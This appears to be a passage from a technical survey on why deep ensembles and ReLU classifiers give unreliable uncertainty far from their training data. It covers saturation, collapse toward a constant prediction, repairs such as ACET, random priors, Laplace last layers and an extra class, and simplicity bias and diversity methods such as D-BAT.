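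Saturation can account for both patterns, because the members' plateaus need not lie further apart than the predictions leading up to them. The networks' input probably contributes too. It is a numerical description of each atom's neighbourhood, and such descriptions usually ignore atoms beyond a cutoff distance. Once a crystal is stretched until neighbouring atoms are further apart than the cutoff, stretching it more doesn't change the input. Kurniawan and colleagues also used the spread without calibrating it. Multiplying it by a constant would make it larger, but it would still level off.

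### Two radial experiments

The x² example above used assumed slopes, but Rocha and colleagues measured the disagreement of trained regression ensembles on two targets that depend only on the distance r from the origin. On one of these, the inverse-square law 1/r², an ordinary ReLU ensemble had an error of 2.42 at radii outside the training range, and its disagreement was only 0.09 times that error. Rocha and colleagues attribute this to the members all continuing in a straight line in the same direction. If the disagreement is read as a standard deviation, Krogh and Vedelsby's identity implies that less than 1% of the members' average squared error came from their differences, and the rest was an error they shared.

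They compared this with an ensemble whose members received r in place of the two coordinates, so that rotating an input could not change the prediction. Building in this correct symmetry solved the problem at angles absent from the training data, where the error was 0.046, against 0.049 on familiar inputs, and the disagreement was 1.85 times the error. It did not solve the problem at unseen radii, where the members had to rely on the function of r they had fitted. The error there was 4.88, twice that of the ordinary ensemble, and the disagreement remained unreliable.

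The other target was a chirp, sin(x² + y²), a wave whose ripples get closer together farther from the origin. The training data were 1,200 points in a quarter ring with radii from 1 to 2.2, and the test queries had radii from 2.2 to 4. The chirp depends only on u = x² + y² and repeats whenever u increases by 2π. The training data cover u from 1 to 4.84. Anyone who knows this law can determine the chirp's value at a query from the training data if subtracting a multiple of 2π brings the query's u into that interval. This was true of 56.3% of the queries, which lie in two bands, with radii from about 2.70 to 3.34 and from 3.68 to 4.

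| | Determined by the law | Not determined |
|---|---|---|
| Share of queries | 56.3% | 43.7% |
| Error of a six-member ensemble | 4.43 | 4.21 |
| Disagreement relative to error | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Average disagreement | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Average distance to the nearest training point | 1.16 | 0.82 |

(The average disagreements divided by the errors do not give the ratios in the table, presumably because the averages were taken in different ways.)

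The chirp stays between −1 and 1, so the ensemble's average error above 4 means that its predictions had left that range. Checking for predictions outside it would have given a better warning than the disagreement. A symbolic search that recovered the formula from the same training data answered the determined queries with an error of about 10⁻¹⁶.

Distance and disagreement were both higher on the determined queries. As detectors of undetermined queries, distance would have an AUROC of 31% and disagreement 33%, both well below chance. Rocha and colleagues conclude that being far from the data is not the same as being unanswerable, and that an estimator without access to the law cannot distinguish the two.

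The conclusion is sound, but the reversed ranking depends heavily on the choice of radii. The first undetermined band begins right at the edge of the training data, which lowers the average distance for that group. Over many periods the bands would alternate, and distance would barely predict whether a query is determined. The ensemble's greater uncertainty about the determined queries was reasonable, because it had not learned the law and its error on them was slightly higher. Its disagreement was correctly higher where its error was higher, but was less than a quarter of the size it should have been.

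### Agreement on a constant

In these experiments the predictions moved far away from the data. Members can also come to agree because their predictions stop responding to the input. Kang and colleagues found this for images that became less familiar without becoming brighter. The features shrank, so the biases mostly determined the predictions.

They traced the shrinking to the shape of the weight matrices. In the later layers of a trained network, each matrix acts mainly on a small subspace of the possible features, and the features of training images lie mostly within that subspace. When an image is rotated or noisy, more of its feature vector falls outside it. Multiplying by the matrix discards most of that part, and the shrinking accumulates from layer to layer. The effect also appeared in a larger network trained on ImageNet and tested on sketches and artistic renditions of the same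 classes.

*Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) reports the same shrinking in a classifier with two features, where unfamiliar inputs gathered near the origin rather than along the decision boundaries.

Kang and colleagues then calculated what a network outputs when the features entering one of its last layers are set to zero. The result was close to what they call the optimal constant solution, the single output that minimises training loss for a model that ignores its input. Across eight datasets of images and text, the average prediction moved toward this constant as the test data became easier to distinguish from the training data.

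This finding comes from single networks, but it has a direct consequence for ensembles. The constant depends only on the loss and the training labels, which all members share. If every member's predictions drift toward it, their disagreement fades regardless of their starting weights. On realistic distribution shifts, the predictions moved closer to the constant without reaching it, so some disagreement should remain.

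*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) derives a stricter version for tabular foundation models, which read a table of labelled examples and predict labels for new rows without further training. It assumes that when a row is sufficiently unfamiliar, the model's attention gives all the labelled examples about equal weight. The features then no longer depend on the new row, so the model makes the same prediction for every such row.

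Whether an ensemble that agrees on a constant counts as confident depends on the loss and on the labels.

| Training loss | Constant | Disagreement | Other sign of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, ten equally common classes | 0.1 for every class | 0 | Entropy of 2.30 nats, the maximum |
| Cross-entropy, 99% of labels in one of two classes | 0.99 for that class | 0 | Entropy of 0.06 nats |
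| Squared error | Mean of the training targets | 0 | None |
| Gaussian likelihood | Mean and variance of the training targets | 0 | High predicted noise |

With balanced classes, the ensemble's prediction has low confidence and high predictive entropy, so either measure can flag the input as unfamiliar. Mutual information is low because all the members make the same uncertain prediction, so a detector that uses it alone would miss these inputs.

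When the classes are very unequal, the constant is itself a confident prediction. If 99% of the training scans are healthy, every member of the ensemble would drift toward classifying an unfamiliar scan as healthy. The predicted probability may stop short of 99%, however. In the simplified networks that Kang and colleagues analysed, the final bias depends on the labels of the training examples nearest the decision boundary, and these can be more evenly balanced than the whole dataset.

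A squared-error ensemble's only measure of uncertainty is the spread of its members' predictions, so it appears certain when they all predict the mean target. Rocha and colleagues consider this more dangerous in one respect than a prediction that diverges to infinity, because a plausible, moderate value arouses less suspicion. Members trained with a Gaussian likelihood do predict a larger variance, but the usual decomposition of uncertainty classifies it as aleatoric, which wrongly suggests that more data would not help.

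The rewards used in training can also be chosen so that the constant leads to a cautious decision. Kang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 to predict the reward for each answer, which was 1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the constant is −3.5 for naming any class and 0 for abstaining, so a network whose predictions have fully reached the constant abstains. As they added noise to the images, this network abstained more often, while an ordinary classifier, whose training never included abstaining as a correct answer, kept naming classes.

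## Repairs that change a network's behaviour far from the data

A ReLU classifier becomes certain far from its data because of the shape of its function, so a repair has to change either that function or how its output becomes a probability. Researchers have tried both, and several of the resulting methods have proven behaviour in the limit of infinitely large inputs, but most unfamiliar inputs are far from that limit.

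### Training on noise

The most direct approach is to include unfamiliar inputs in training and penalise confidence on them. Hein and colleagues did this with noise images. Their loss is

average cross-entropy on the training data + λ E[maxₖ log pₖ(Z)]

where Z is a random noise image and pₖ(Z) is the probability of class k. The second term is smallest when all classes have the same probability. With λ = 1, half of every training batch consists of noise. Some of the noise images are training images with shuffled pixels and the rest have uniformly random pixels. A blur gives both kinds some smooth structure.

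Confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA) adds noise images to training and penalises the network's confidence on them. Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) is a stricter version. It starts from each noise image and uses 40 steps of gradient ascent to search for the image with the highest confidence that differs from it by at most 0.3 in any pixel. The loss then penalises the confidence on that image instead.

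For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the average confidence was as follows.

| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Objects from CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |

With ten classes, the lowest possible confidence is 10%. Neither method increased the test error. With CEDA, however, small alterations to the noise brought the confidence back to almost 100%. ACET prevented this. Both methods also lowered confidence on images of house numbers, but they made no real difference for classrooms or unfamiliar objects, which look much more like the training photographs than like blurred noise.

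ACET doesn't change the limit, because the networks it trains are still ReLU networks. With ACET, the median factor by which noise had to be scaled up before confidence reached 99.9% rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 and from 28.1 to 49.8 on SVHN, but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100. On MNIST it rose from 1.5 to 3 × 10¹⁵, which suggests that training had made the slopes of the logits almost equal in those directions.

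If every member of an ensemble were trained this way, they would all predict uniform probabilities for noise, so a detector based on mutual information would miss the noise.

### Random functions and anchors

Another approach is meant to keep the members' predictions different where there are no data. It comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. If an agent has never received a reward, every member of an ensemble may learn to predict zero everywhere, so the members agree even about situations the agent has never tried and should explore.

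Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave each ensemble member a second network with fixed random weights. Member k predicts fₖ(x) + pₖ(x), where pₖ is the fixed network and fₖ is the trained one. The sum has to match the target at the training inputs, so fₖ learns to cancel pₖ there, but nothing forces it to do so elsewhere.

Suppose a linear model predicts θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, and x₂ was zero in every training example. The data do not constrain θ₂, and ordinary weight decay pulls it to zero in every member, so the members agree whatever the value of x₂. With random priors, each member keeps the θ₂ of its own random function. If these values have variance λ, they add λx₂² to the variance of the predictions. Osband and colleagues proved that, for linear models with a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, this procedure samples exactly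 from the Bayesian posterior, provided each member also trains on targets with its own added noise.

Anchored ensembles, which Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, need no second network. Each member draws a set of anchor weights from the prior, and weight decay pulls its weights toward these anchors instead of toward zero. For regression, the loss of one member is

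(1/N) Σₙ (yₙ − ŷₙ)² + (1/N) Σᵢ (τ²/sᵢ²)(θᵢ − aᵢ)²

where τ² is the noise variance, sᵢ² is the prior variance of weight i and aᵢ is its anchor. Some weights have no effect on the training predictions, such as the output weight of a ReLU unit that is off for all the training data. These weights end up exactly at their anchors, so they vary across members as much as the prior says they should.

The other weights vary too little across the anchored members. For a single weight with prior variance s² and true posterior variance v, the members have variance v²/s². If the data have reduced the variance to a tenth of its prior value, the members have only a tenth of the true posterior variance. The noise that Osband and colleagues add to the targets would supply the missing variance.

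Pearce and colleagues trained five-member ensembles on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and counted how often each ensemble's confidence was at least 90%.

| Test images | No weight decay | Decay toward zero | Decay toward anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 4.5% | 14.3% | 0.6% |
| Photographs (CIFAR) | 30.1% | 11.5% | 6.5% |
| "Edge" cases | 58.1% | 42.9% | 45.2% |

In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiment, the edge cases were classes held out of training. These were the hardest cases for all three ensembles, and anchoring gave no advantage over ordinary weight decay on them.

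Neither anchoring nor adding a function pₖ to each member fₖ removes saturation. An anchored member is an ordinary ReLU network with different weights. If pₖ is a ReLU network, so is fₖ + pₖ, because adding the outputs of two ReLU networks gives a larger ReLU network. Each member's prediction still becomes certain far enough from the data, but the predictions are more likely to differ.

A simple model shows roughly how much more likely this is. Suppose that along some ray, the logit gap of member k grows with slope a + bₖ. All members share a, and bₖ is an independent Gaussian contribution from the prior, with mean zero and standard deviation s.

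| s/a | Chance that one member dissents | Chance that five members are unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 16% | 42% |
| 3 | 37% | 11% |

However large s is, the members' two-class votes can be no more varied than independent coin tosses. Five members would therefore still all agree on about one ray in 16, and on those rays the ensemble is as certain as it would be without random priors. Ten members would all agree on only about one ray in 512, so adding members helps more here than in an ensemble whose members share the same slope. These figures assume that the members vote independently. If the prior pₖ is nearly straight over the training range and beyond, the trained network fₖ can learn to cancel it everywhere, leaving little variation between members.

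The user also has to choose the prior, and results can depend on choosing well. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) reports that random prior functions were crucial for improving on plain deep ensembles at joint prediction, which means assigning probabilities to the labels of several inputs together. However, the experimenters drew the prior functions from the same process that generated the data, and someone with a real dataset doesn't know that process.

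### A Gaussian over the last layer

The members of an ensemble can also differ only in their last layer, which makes the limit far from the data easy to calculate. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) kept a trained network's feature extractor φ fixed and replaced the last layer's weights w with a Gaussian distribution of mean μ and covariance Σ. With two classes, the logit gap wᵀφ(x) is then Gaussian, with mean μᵀφ(x) and variance φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x).

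Along a ray, the features eventually become an affine function of the scale, φ(tx) = tu + c. For large t this gives

mean of the gap ≈ t μᵀu

standard deviation of the gap ≈ t √(uᵀΣu)

Both grow in proportion to t. A standard approximation to the averaged probability divides the mean by √(1 + π·variance/8) before applying the sigmoid function, which turns a logit gap into a probability. As t grows, the 1 becomes negligible and t cancels, leaving

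confidence → sigmoid(√(8/π) r), with r = |μᵀu| / √(uᵀΣu)

The voting argument gives the exact limit of the averaged confidence. Each draw of w is a classifier that eventually becomes certain, so the average approaches the share of draws on the majority side, which is Φ(r). This limit is below 1 but can be very close to it. It is 0.54 for r = 0.1, 0.84 for r = 1 and 0.9987 for r = 3.

Kristiadi and colleagues obtained the Gaussian from a Laplace approximation, which centres it on the trained weights and sets its covariance to the inverse curvature of the loss, with the prior term included in the loss. This needs no retraining. A wider prior lowers confidence far from the data, but also on familiar inputs. They chose the prior's width to give high confidence on held-out data and high entropy on noise images, so this method also relied on a choice of noise.

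On two-class tasks, average confidence on noise scaled up by a factor of 100 was 50.6% with CIFAR-10 classes and 67.5% with MNIST digits, compared with at least 98.9% for the ordinary networks. With all ten classes and a factor of 2,000, the CIFAR-10 network's confidence was 17.4% and its AUROC for detecting the scaled noise was 100%. For the MNIST network, the figures were 99.9% and 9.6%. Both networks had the same kind of Gaussian last layer, and the theory, which covers two classes, gives no reason to expect the constant to be low.

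The gain was small for unfamiliar images of normal brightness. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, the AUROC rose from 95.8% to 96.4% for images of house numbers and from 91.9% to 92.7% for images of classrooms.

*Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* by Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025) extends the formula for averaged probabilities to many classes without random sampling. It replaces the softmax with a function that acts on each logit separately, such as Φ, and then normalises the results. For a logit with mean m and variance v, the average of Φ is exactly Φ(m/√(1 + v)). This reduces the computation needed for predictions, but it does not change the limit, because m/√(1 + v) still approaches a constant if m and √v both grow in proportion to t.

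### Adding variance that grows faster

To reduce the confidence to chance, the standard deviation has to grow faster than the mean. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2021) achieve this in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* by adding a random function made of infinitely many ReLU units.

In one dimension, spread units max(0, x − c) evenly over all positive positions c and give them independent random weights. At a point x > 0, only the units with c < x are on, and each contributes variance in proportion to (x − c)². The total is

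σ² ∫₀ˣ (x − c)² dc = σ²x³/3

The variance keeps growing cubically because there are infinitely many units, so new ones keep switching on as x increases. With a finite number, the growth would become quadratic after the last unit switched on. A mirror image of these units covers negative x, and if the input has several coordinates, the method averages their variances.

The method adds this variance to every logit and leaves the mean unchanged. The standard deviation now grows like t^1.5 and the mean like t, so the ratio of mean to standard deviation falls like 1/√t. The random part eventually outweighs what the network learned, so the draws' votes split evenly among the C classes and the probability of each class approaches 1/C.

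However, the fall is slow. The small network from before has a logit gap of 0.5t, and we can suppose that the Gaussian last layer gives this gap a variance of 0.04t², to which the extension adds 0.01t³.

| t | Plain network | Gaussian last layer | With the extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.993 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

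At t = 10 the network with the extension is still more confident than at t = 1. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only the limit and gives no guarantee at any particular distance. A larger σ² would make confidence fall faster, but would also lower it near the data.

Kristiadi and colleagues note that the basic version hardly affects uncertainty near the data. So they also apply the extra variance to the hidden layers' features, where an unfamiliar image may lie further from the training images than it does in pixel space. They measured the percentage of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones. On CIFAR-10, this averaged 29.8% over five test sets for the Gaussian last layer and 29.6% with the extension. It fell to 24.2% only when they also used noise images to set the amount of variance. On MNIST, the extension reduced it from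 24.8% to 3.9% without noise images.

Another limitation is that the extension's variance depends on an input's distance from the origin, not from the training examples, and the user has to centre the data there first. If the data form two clusters on either side of the origin, an input in the gap between them gets almost no extra variance.

### Why exact Bayesian inference is not enough

Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) argue in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* that replacing these approximate Bayesian methods with exact inference would not solve the problem. Suppose a model class contains just two functions, g and h, which differ at every input, and the data come from g. Enough data in one small region will rule out h. The posterior then contains only g, so no epistemic uncertainty remains, even far from the data.

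A neural network can represent far more than two functions, but the prior still determines which of them remain plausible after training and how much they differ away from the data. Henning and colleagues studied this without approximations by using infinitely wide networks, which are Gaussian processes when their random weights are suitably distributed. They compared the distance-based kernel from the first section with the kernel of a ReLU network, on data from two clusters in the plane. The distance-based kernel gave low uncertainty around the clusters and high uncertainty elsewhere. The uncertainty from the ReLU kernel followed the data much less closely.

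The formula for the ReLU kernel shows one reason. With one hidden layer, weight variance σ_w², bias variance σ_b² and d input features, the variance at x before seeing any data is

σ_b² + (σ_w²/2)(σ_b² + σ_w²‖x‖²/d)

With a distance-based kernel, the prior variance is the same everywhere, so only the data can lower it. With a ReLU kernel, it is already low near the origin, so a faint, unfamiliar image can have a lower prior variance than a bright, familiar one.

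D'Angelo and Henning (2021) found this kind of overlap in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*. They trained an infinitely wide ReLU network on pairs of handwritten digits, using 1,000 examples per pair. The network was much more uncertain about the most uncertain test digit than about the least uncertain picture of clothing. This compares only the two extremes, so it does not measure how often the ranking is wrong.

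They also point out that a prior can improve predictions while making it harder to detect inputs far from the training data. If a function is known to be periodic, a periodic kernel can predict it accurately far outside the training range. In their example, the test error was 0.014 with the periodic kernel and 0.029 with the distance-based kernel, but the periodic kernel's uncertainty no longer showed where the data were. If the function is periodic, the model's confidence far from the data is correct, as it would be for someone who knew the law behind the chirp in the previous section.

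Bayesian methods may still help in practice despite this objection. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, found that Bayesian detection scores outperformed the corresponding non-Bayesian ones on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with at most 5,000 training examples. With so few examples, the prior influences the posterior more, so the choice of prior should matter even more.

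### An extra class that wins far away

The last repair needs neither a prior nor an ensemble. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, add an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. The ordinary logits are linear in the features G(x), but the extra class has the logit

Σᵢ wᵢ Gᵢ(x)² + b, with every wᵢ > 0

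Far along a ray, the features grow in proportion to t. The ordinary logits then grow at most like t, while the extra class's logit grows like t², so the probability of the extra class tends to 1. This holds for almost every direction in a ReLU network, unless the features stop growing. Members of an ensemble built this way would also agree far from the data, but they would all predict the extra class, which marks the input as unfamiliar.

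Ignoring the biases, the extra class is certain to score higher than class c once the feature vector is longer than ‖w_c‖/w_min, where w_c holds the weights of class c and w_min is the smallest weight of the extra class. If ‖w_c‖ = 5 and w_min = 0.01, that length is 500. But unfamiliar images of ordinary brightness tend to produce shorter feature vectors than familiar ones, which makes the squared term smaller. To detect these images, Rashid and colleagues trained the extra class on 300,000 miscellaneous images.

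Several methods were compared by the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. The far-away inputs were noise images scaled up by a factor of 10,000. The ordinary test sets were other image collections and two kinds of unscaled noise.

| Method | CIFAR-10, far away | CIFAR-10, ordinary test sets | MNIST, ordinary test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
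| Ordinary classifier | 100% | 51.1% | 10.9% |
| Uniform predictions on the miscellaneous images | 100% | 11.7% | 5.5% |
| Extra class with a linear logit | 20% | 5.7% | 3.3% |
| Extra class with a squared logit | 0% | 6.0% | 6.6% |
| Gaussian mixture fitted to the features | 0% | 38.0% | 47.7% |

The squared logit solved the far-away problem, but the linear one was unreliable there. The 20% is an average over five runs, and its large error bar is what one complete failure and four successes would give. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 test sets, the two extra classes did about equally well, so the miscellaneous training images probably account for most of the improvement there.

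How well a repair worked far from the training data was a poor guide to how well it worked nearby. Training for uniform predictions on the miscellaneous images failed on every far-away CIFAR-10 input, yet it cut the error on the ordinary test sets from 51.1% to 11.7%. The Gaussian mixture, which measures how typical an input's features are, caught every far-away input, but on the ordinary MNIST test sets it let through more than four times as many unfamiliar images as a classifier with no repair.

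## Members that learn the same simple feature

Guarantees about very large inputs don't apply to a picture of a cow on sand, where only the combination of features is new. The members of an ensemble will disagree about such a picture only if they rely on different features, but gradient training tends to produce networks that rely on the simplest feature that predicts the label, whatever the random seed. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias.

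### Simplicity as a number of straight pieces

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, define a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. They built datasets in which this number is known. A linear coordinate is positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single threshold separates them. A five-slab coordinate has five bands that alternate between the classes, so separating them takes four thresholds, and a seven-slab coordinate takes six.

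The main dataset has one linear coordinate and 49 five-slab coordinates. Each coordinate alone predicts the label perfectly, so a network could use any or all of them. A second dataset uses real images. Images in one class combine a handwritten zero with a photograph of a car, and images in the other combine a handwritten one with a photograph of a truck. The digits are much easier to tell apart than the vehicles.

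Shah and colleagues tested which features a trained network uses by replacing one feature of each test input with the same feature from another input chosen at random. The feature keeps its usual range of values but is no longer related to the label. The network depends on the feature if its performance falls to chance, and doesn't use it if its outputs stay the same.

Randomising the linear coordinate reduced the networks to guessing, while randomising all the slab coordinates at once had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. On the joined images, four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. Other optimisers, other activation functions, dropout and weight decay made no difference on the slab data.

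In about half of the randomised pictures, the digit matches one class and the vehicle matches the other. A classifier that used both features should be less confident on these pictures. But the distribution of the networks' logits hardly changed, so they were about as confident on a zero joined to a truck as on a zero joined to a car.

Shah and colleagues also found that starting weights had little influence. They started some networks partway between random weights and the weights of a network that already classified by slabs. Networks that started up to halfway toward the slab network's weights still ended training using only the linear coordinate.

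Networks can rely on the simplest feature even when a more complex one would be more accurate. When the linear coordinate allowed at most 95% accuracy and the slabs allowed 100%, the networks reached about 95% on test data, and a search over 180 training configurations did not improve on this.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) suggests when a network should switch from a simple feature to a complex one. It treats learning as compression, so the best model has the smallest total number of bits needed to describe the model and then the labels given its predictions. Suppose a complex feature is always right but takes 10,000 more bits to describe than a simple one that is wrong on 5% of examples. Encoding the simple feature's errors takes about 0.29 bits per training example, so the complex feature gives the shorter total once there are more than about 35,000 examples. If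 the simple feature is never wrong in training, as when every cow in the training set stands on grass, there are no errors to encode, and no amount of similar data will shift the preference.

### Ensembles of such networks

Shah and colleagues trained ensembles on two datasets. In one, the linear coordinate was uninformative for half of the examples, so it could give at most 75% accuracy (all of one half and half of the other). On each of the other coordinates, the classes alternated across seven slabs with no noise. Single networks scored 75%, and so did ensembles of three, five and ten. Every member had learned nearly the same boundary on the linear coordinate, so they all misclassified the same examples.

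In the other dataset, every coordinate had five slabs, so none was simplest. Training examples were scarce, and single networks again scored about 75%. But networks trained from different seeds now relied on different coordinates. Averaging their predictions improved accuracy by about 15% with five members and 20% with ten.

The random seed can therefore determine which of several equally simple features a member learns, but when one feature is simpler than the rest, members learn that one whatever the seed. Shah and colleagues suspect that ensembles help in practice because they combine several simple, noisy features, such as colour and texture, and not because some members learn shape. This is a conjecture from experiments on artificial data, but those experiments do show that an ensemble can improve accuracy even when all its members ignore the same complex features.

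A theorem in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) explains why the seed can matter so little. It covers infinitely wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained on data whose features are independent given the class. If exactly one feature separates the classes linearly, with a sufficient margin, and training converges, the network's output depends only on that feature. The theorem gives an explicit formula for the learned function that does not depend on the starting weights, so members that had fully converged would give the same output for every input.

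Finite networks came close to this. Morwani and colleagues trained small networks on image features from a pretrained model and counted the mistakes that two independently trained networks shared. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird, the less accurate network also made about 97% of the more accurate network's mistakes. On a ten-class set of everyday objects, the overlap was 93%. Part of this overlap probably comes from training both networks on the same pretrained features.

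### An example with colour and shape

The smallest possible case can be worked out exactly. Class A contains only red circles and class B only blue squares. Encode colour as +3 for red and −3 for blue, and shape as +1 for a circle and −1 for a square. The larger numbers stand for colour being easier to pick up. Each member is a linear classifier whose logit gap in favour of A is

g = w₁ · colour + w₂ · shape

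A gradient step on the cross-entropy loss for a red circle adds a positive multiple of (3, 1) to the weights. A step for a blue square does the same, because the signs of the input and the label both flip. Every step therefore moves the weights in the same direction, whatever the order of the examples. If the starting weights are small and training stops when the gap on the training inputs reaches 5, the weights end up close to (1.5, 0.5).

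| Input | In training? | Logit gap | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | Yes | 5 | 0.993 |
| Blue square | Yes | −5 | 0.007 |
| Red square | No | 4 | 0.982 |
| Blue circle | No | −4 | 0.018 |

A red square could belong to either class, because "red things are A" and "circles are A" both fit the training data perfectly. More red circles or blue squares wouldn't help decide between the two rules. Yet the classifier gives the red square a 0.982 probability of being in class A.

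An ensemble does no better, because its members differ only in the part of their starting weights perpendicular to (3, 1), which training doesn't change. If each starting weight has a standard deviation of 0.1, the gap for a red square has a standard deviation of 0.19 across members, and most of them give A a probability between 0.978 and 0.985. The mutual information is about 0.0003 nats, compared with 0.58 if three members relied on colour and two on shape with the same confidence. Random priors would increase the variation in the part of the weights that training doesn't change, but they don't tend to favour shape.

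So the ensemble is unanimous on the very inputs where the training data don't determine the answer. Adding members or more training data of the same kind doesn't help.

Conflicting examples in the training set would help. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for this kind of linear model. If the unreliable feature has strength β_s and matches the label in a share α of the examples, and the reliable feature has strength β_c, the unreliable one dominates when

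β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

The two sides are proportional to the first gradient step on each weight when both weights start at zero. With strengths of 3 and 1, colour's weight gets the larger step as long as colour matches the label in more than two thirds of the examples. A linear model trained for long enough would still come to rely on shape, because only shape fits every example. When α is 1, colour fits every example too, so there is no such pressure to rely on shape.

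### Penalising members that respond to the same features

The obvious reply is to make diversity part of the training objective. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, did this with input gradients, which measure how a classifier's score changes when each of its inputs changes a little. In the example, the gradient of a member that uses only colour points along the colour axis, and that of a member that uses only shape points along the shape axis. Their dot product is zero, whereas two members that both use colour have a positive one. The training objective for a collection of classifiers is

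Σᵢ lossᵢ + λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Σₖ ∇gᵢ(hₖ) · ∇gⱼ(hₖ)

where hₖ is the feature vector of training example k and gᵢ is member i's score for its top class. The method needs no data beyond the training set. Near a training example, a member's score is roughly its score at that example plus the gradient times the displacement. The ordinary loss makes the scores agree at the example itself, so members with different gradients should increasingly disagree as the input moves away.

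Teney and colleagues tested this on collages of four images, one each from MNIST, SVHN, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. All four images predicted the label in training, but only one did at test time. The table gives the accuracy of the best model in each collection, with chance at 50%.

| Collection | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 models, different seeds only | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
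| 8 models with the penalty | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| 96 models with the penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| Model trained with only that image informative | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

The top row shows how little random seeds contribute. Across five repetitions of that experiment, all 160 models used only the digit. With the penalty, for each of the other images, some models learned to use it, though it took a large collection of models to get much out of the photographs.

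The benefits were smaller on ordinary pictures. For photographs of activities in unusual places, such as climbing on ice instead of rock, the penalty raised the accuracy of a 64-model ensemble from 63.1% to 66.1%. When the models were trained on photographs, cartoons and sketches and tested on paintings, the ensemble's accuracy stayed at 84.6%. Teney and colleagues wanted a varied collection of models so that someone with extra information could choose one good model, not so that the models could be combined in an ensemble.

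*DIVE* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to graphs such as molecules. Each model selects the part of the graph it uses, and a penalty discourages the models from selecting overlapping parts. If one model predicts solubility from rings of atoms, which are easy to detect, the penalty should push another toward the polar groups that make a molecule soluble.

Morwani and colleagues used a more direct method, removing from the data what the first network had used. After training that network, they found the few input directions that dominated its first-layer weights, projected them out of the data, and trained a second network on the remainder. In the colour and shape example, if the first network used only colour, the second would have only shape to learn from. They proved that, for their idealised networks, the two models depend on entirely separate features.

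In practice the separation was partial. On Waterbirds, the share of mistakes that the two networks did not have in common rose from 2.9% to 14.5%. Within each class, the correlation between their logits fell only from 0.997 to 0.938. The pair withstood random noise in the features better than two independently trained networks, but that doesn't show that their disagreement indicates unfamiliar inputs.

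### Rewarding disagreement on unlabelled inputs

Other methods specify where the members should differ. D-BAT, which Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, introduced, needs a set of unlabelled inputs from outside the training distribution. It trains one model normally and then a second, whose loss is the usual loss on the labelled data plus α times an agreement term on the outside inputs. With two classes, this term is

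−log(p₁(A) p₂(B) + p₁(B) p₂(A))

The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that two labels drawn independently from the models' predictions differ. If the first model gives a red square a 0.982 probability of being A, the term is 3.34 when the second model does the same and 0.04 when the second model gives B that probability. The second model must still fit the red circles and blue squares, and classifying by shape lets it do so while disagreeing with the first model about the red square.

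Pagliardini and colleagues proved that this works in the colour and shape setting. If the first model follows colour and the outside inputs include red squares and blue circles in equal numbers, a second model that minimises the objective follows shape and ignores colour.

The experiments compared using unlabelled data from the test distribution as the outside inputs with using a different collection. The figures are for whichever of two models did better on validation data.

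| Task | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled test inputs | D-BAT, other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit joined to clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit joined to vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Tumour images from a new hospital | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

In the first two tasks, the digit was uninformative at test time, so ordinary training performed near chance. On a dataset of household objects with no built-in shortcut, D-BAT barely changed the performance of a single model.

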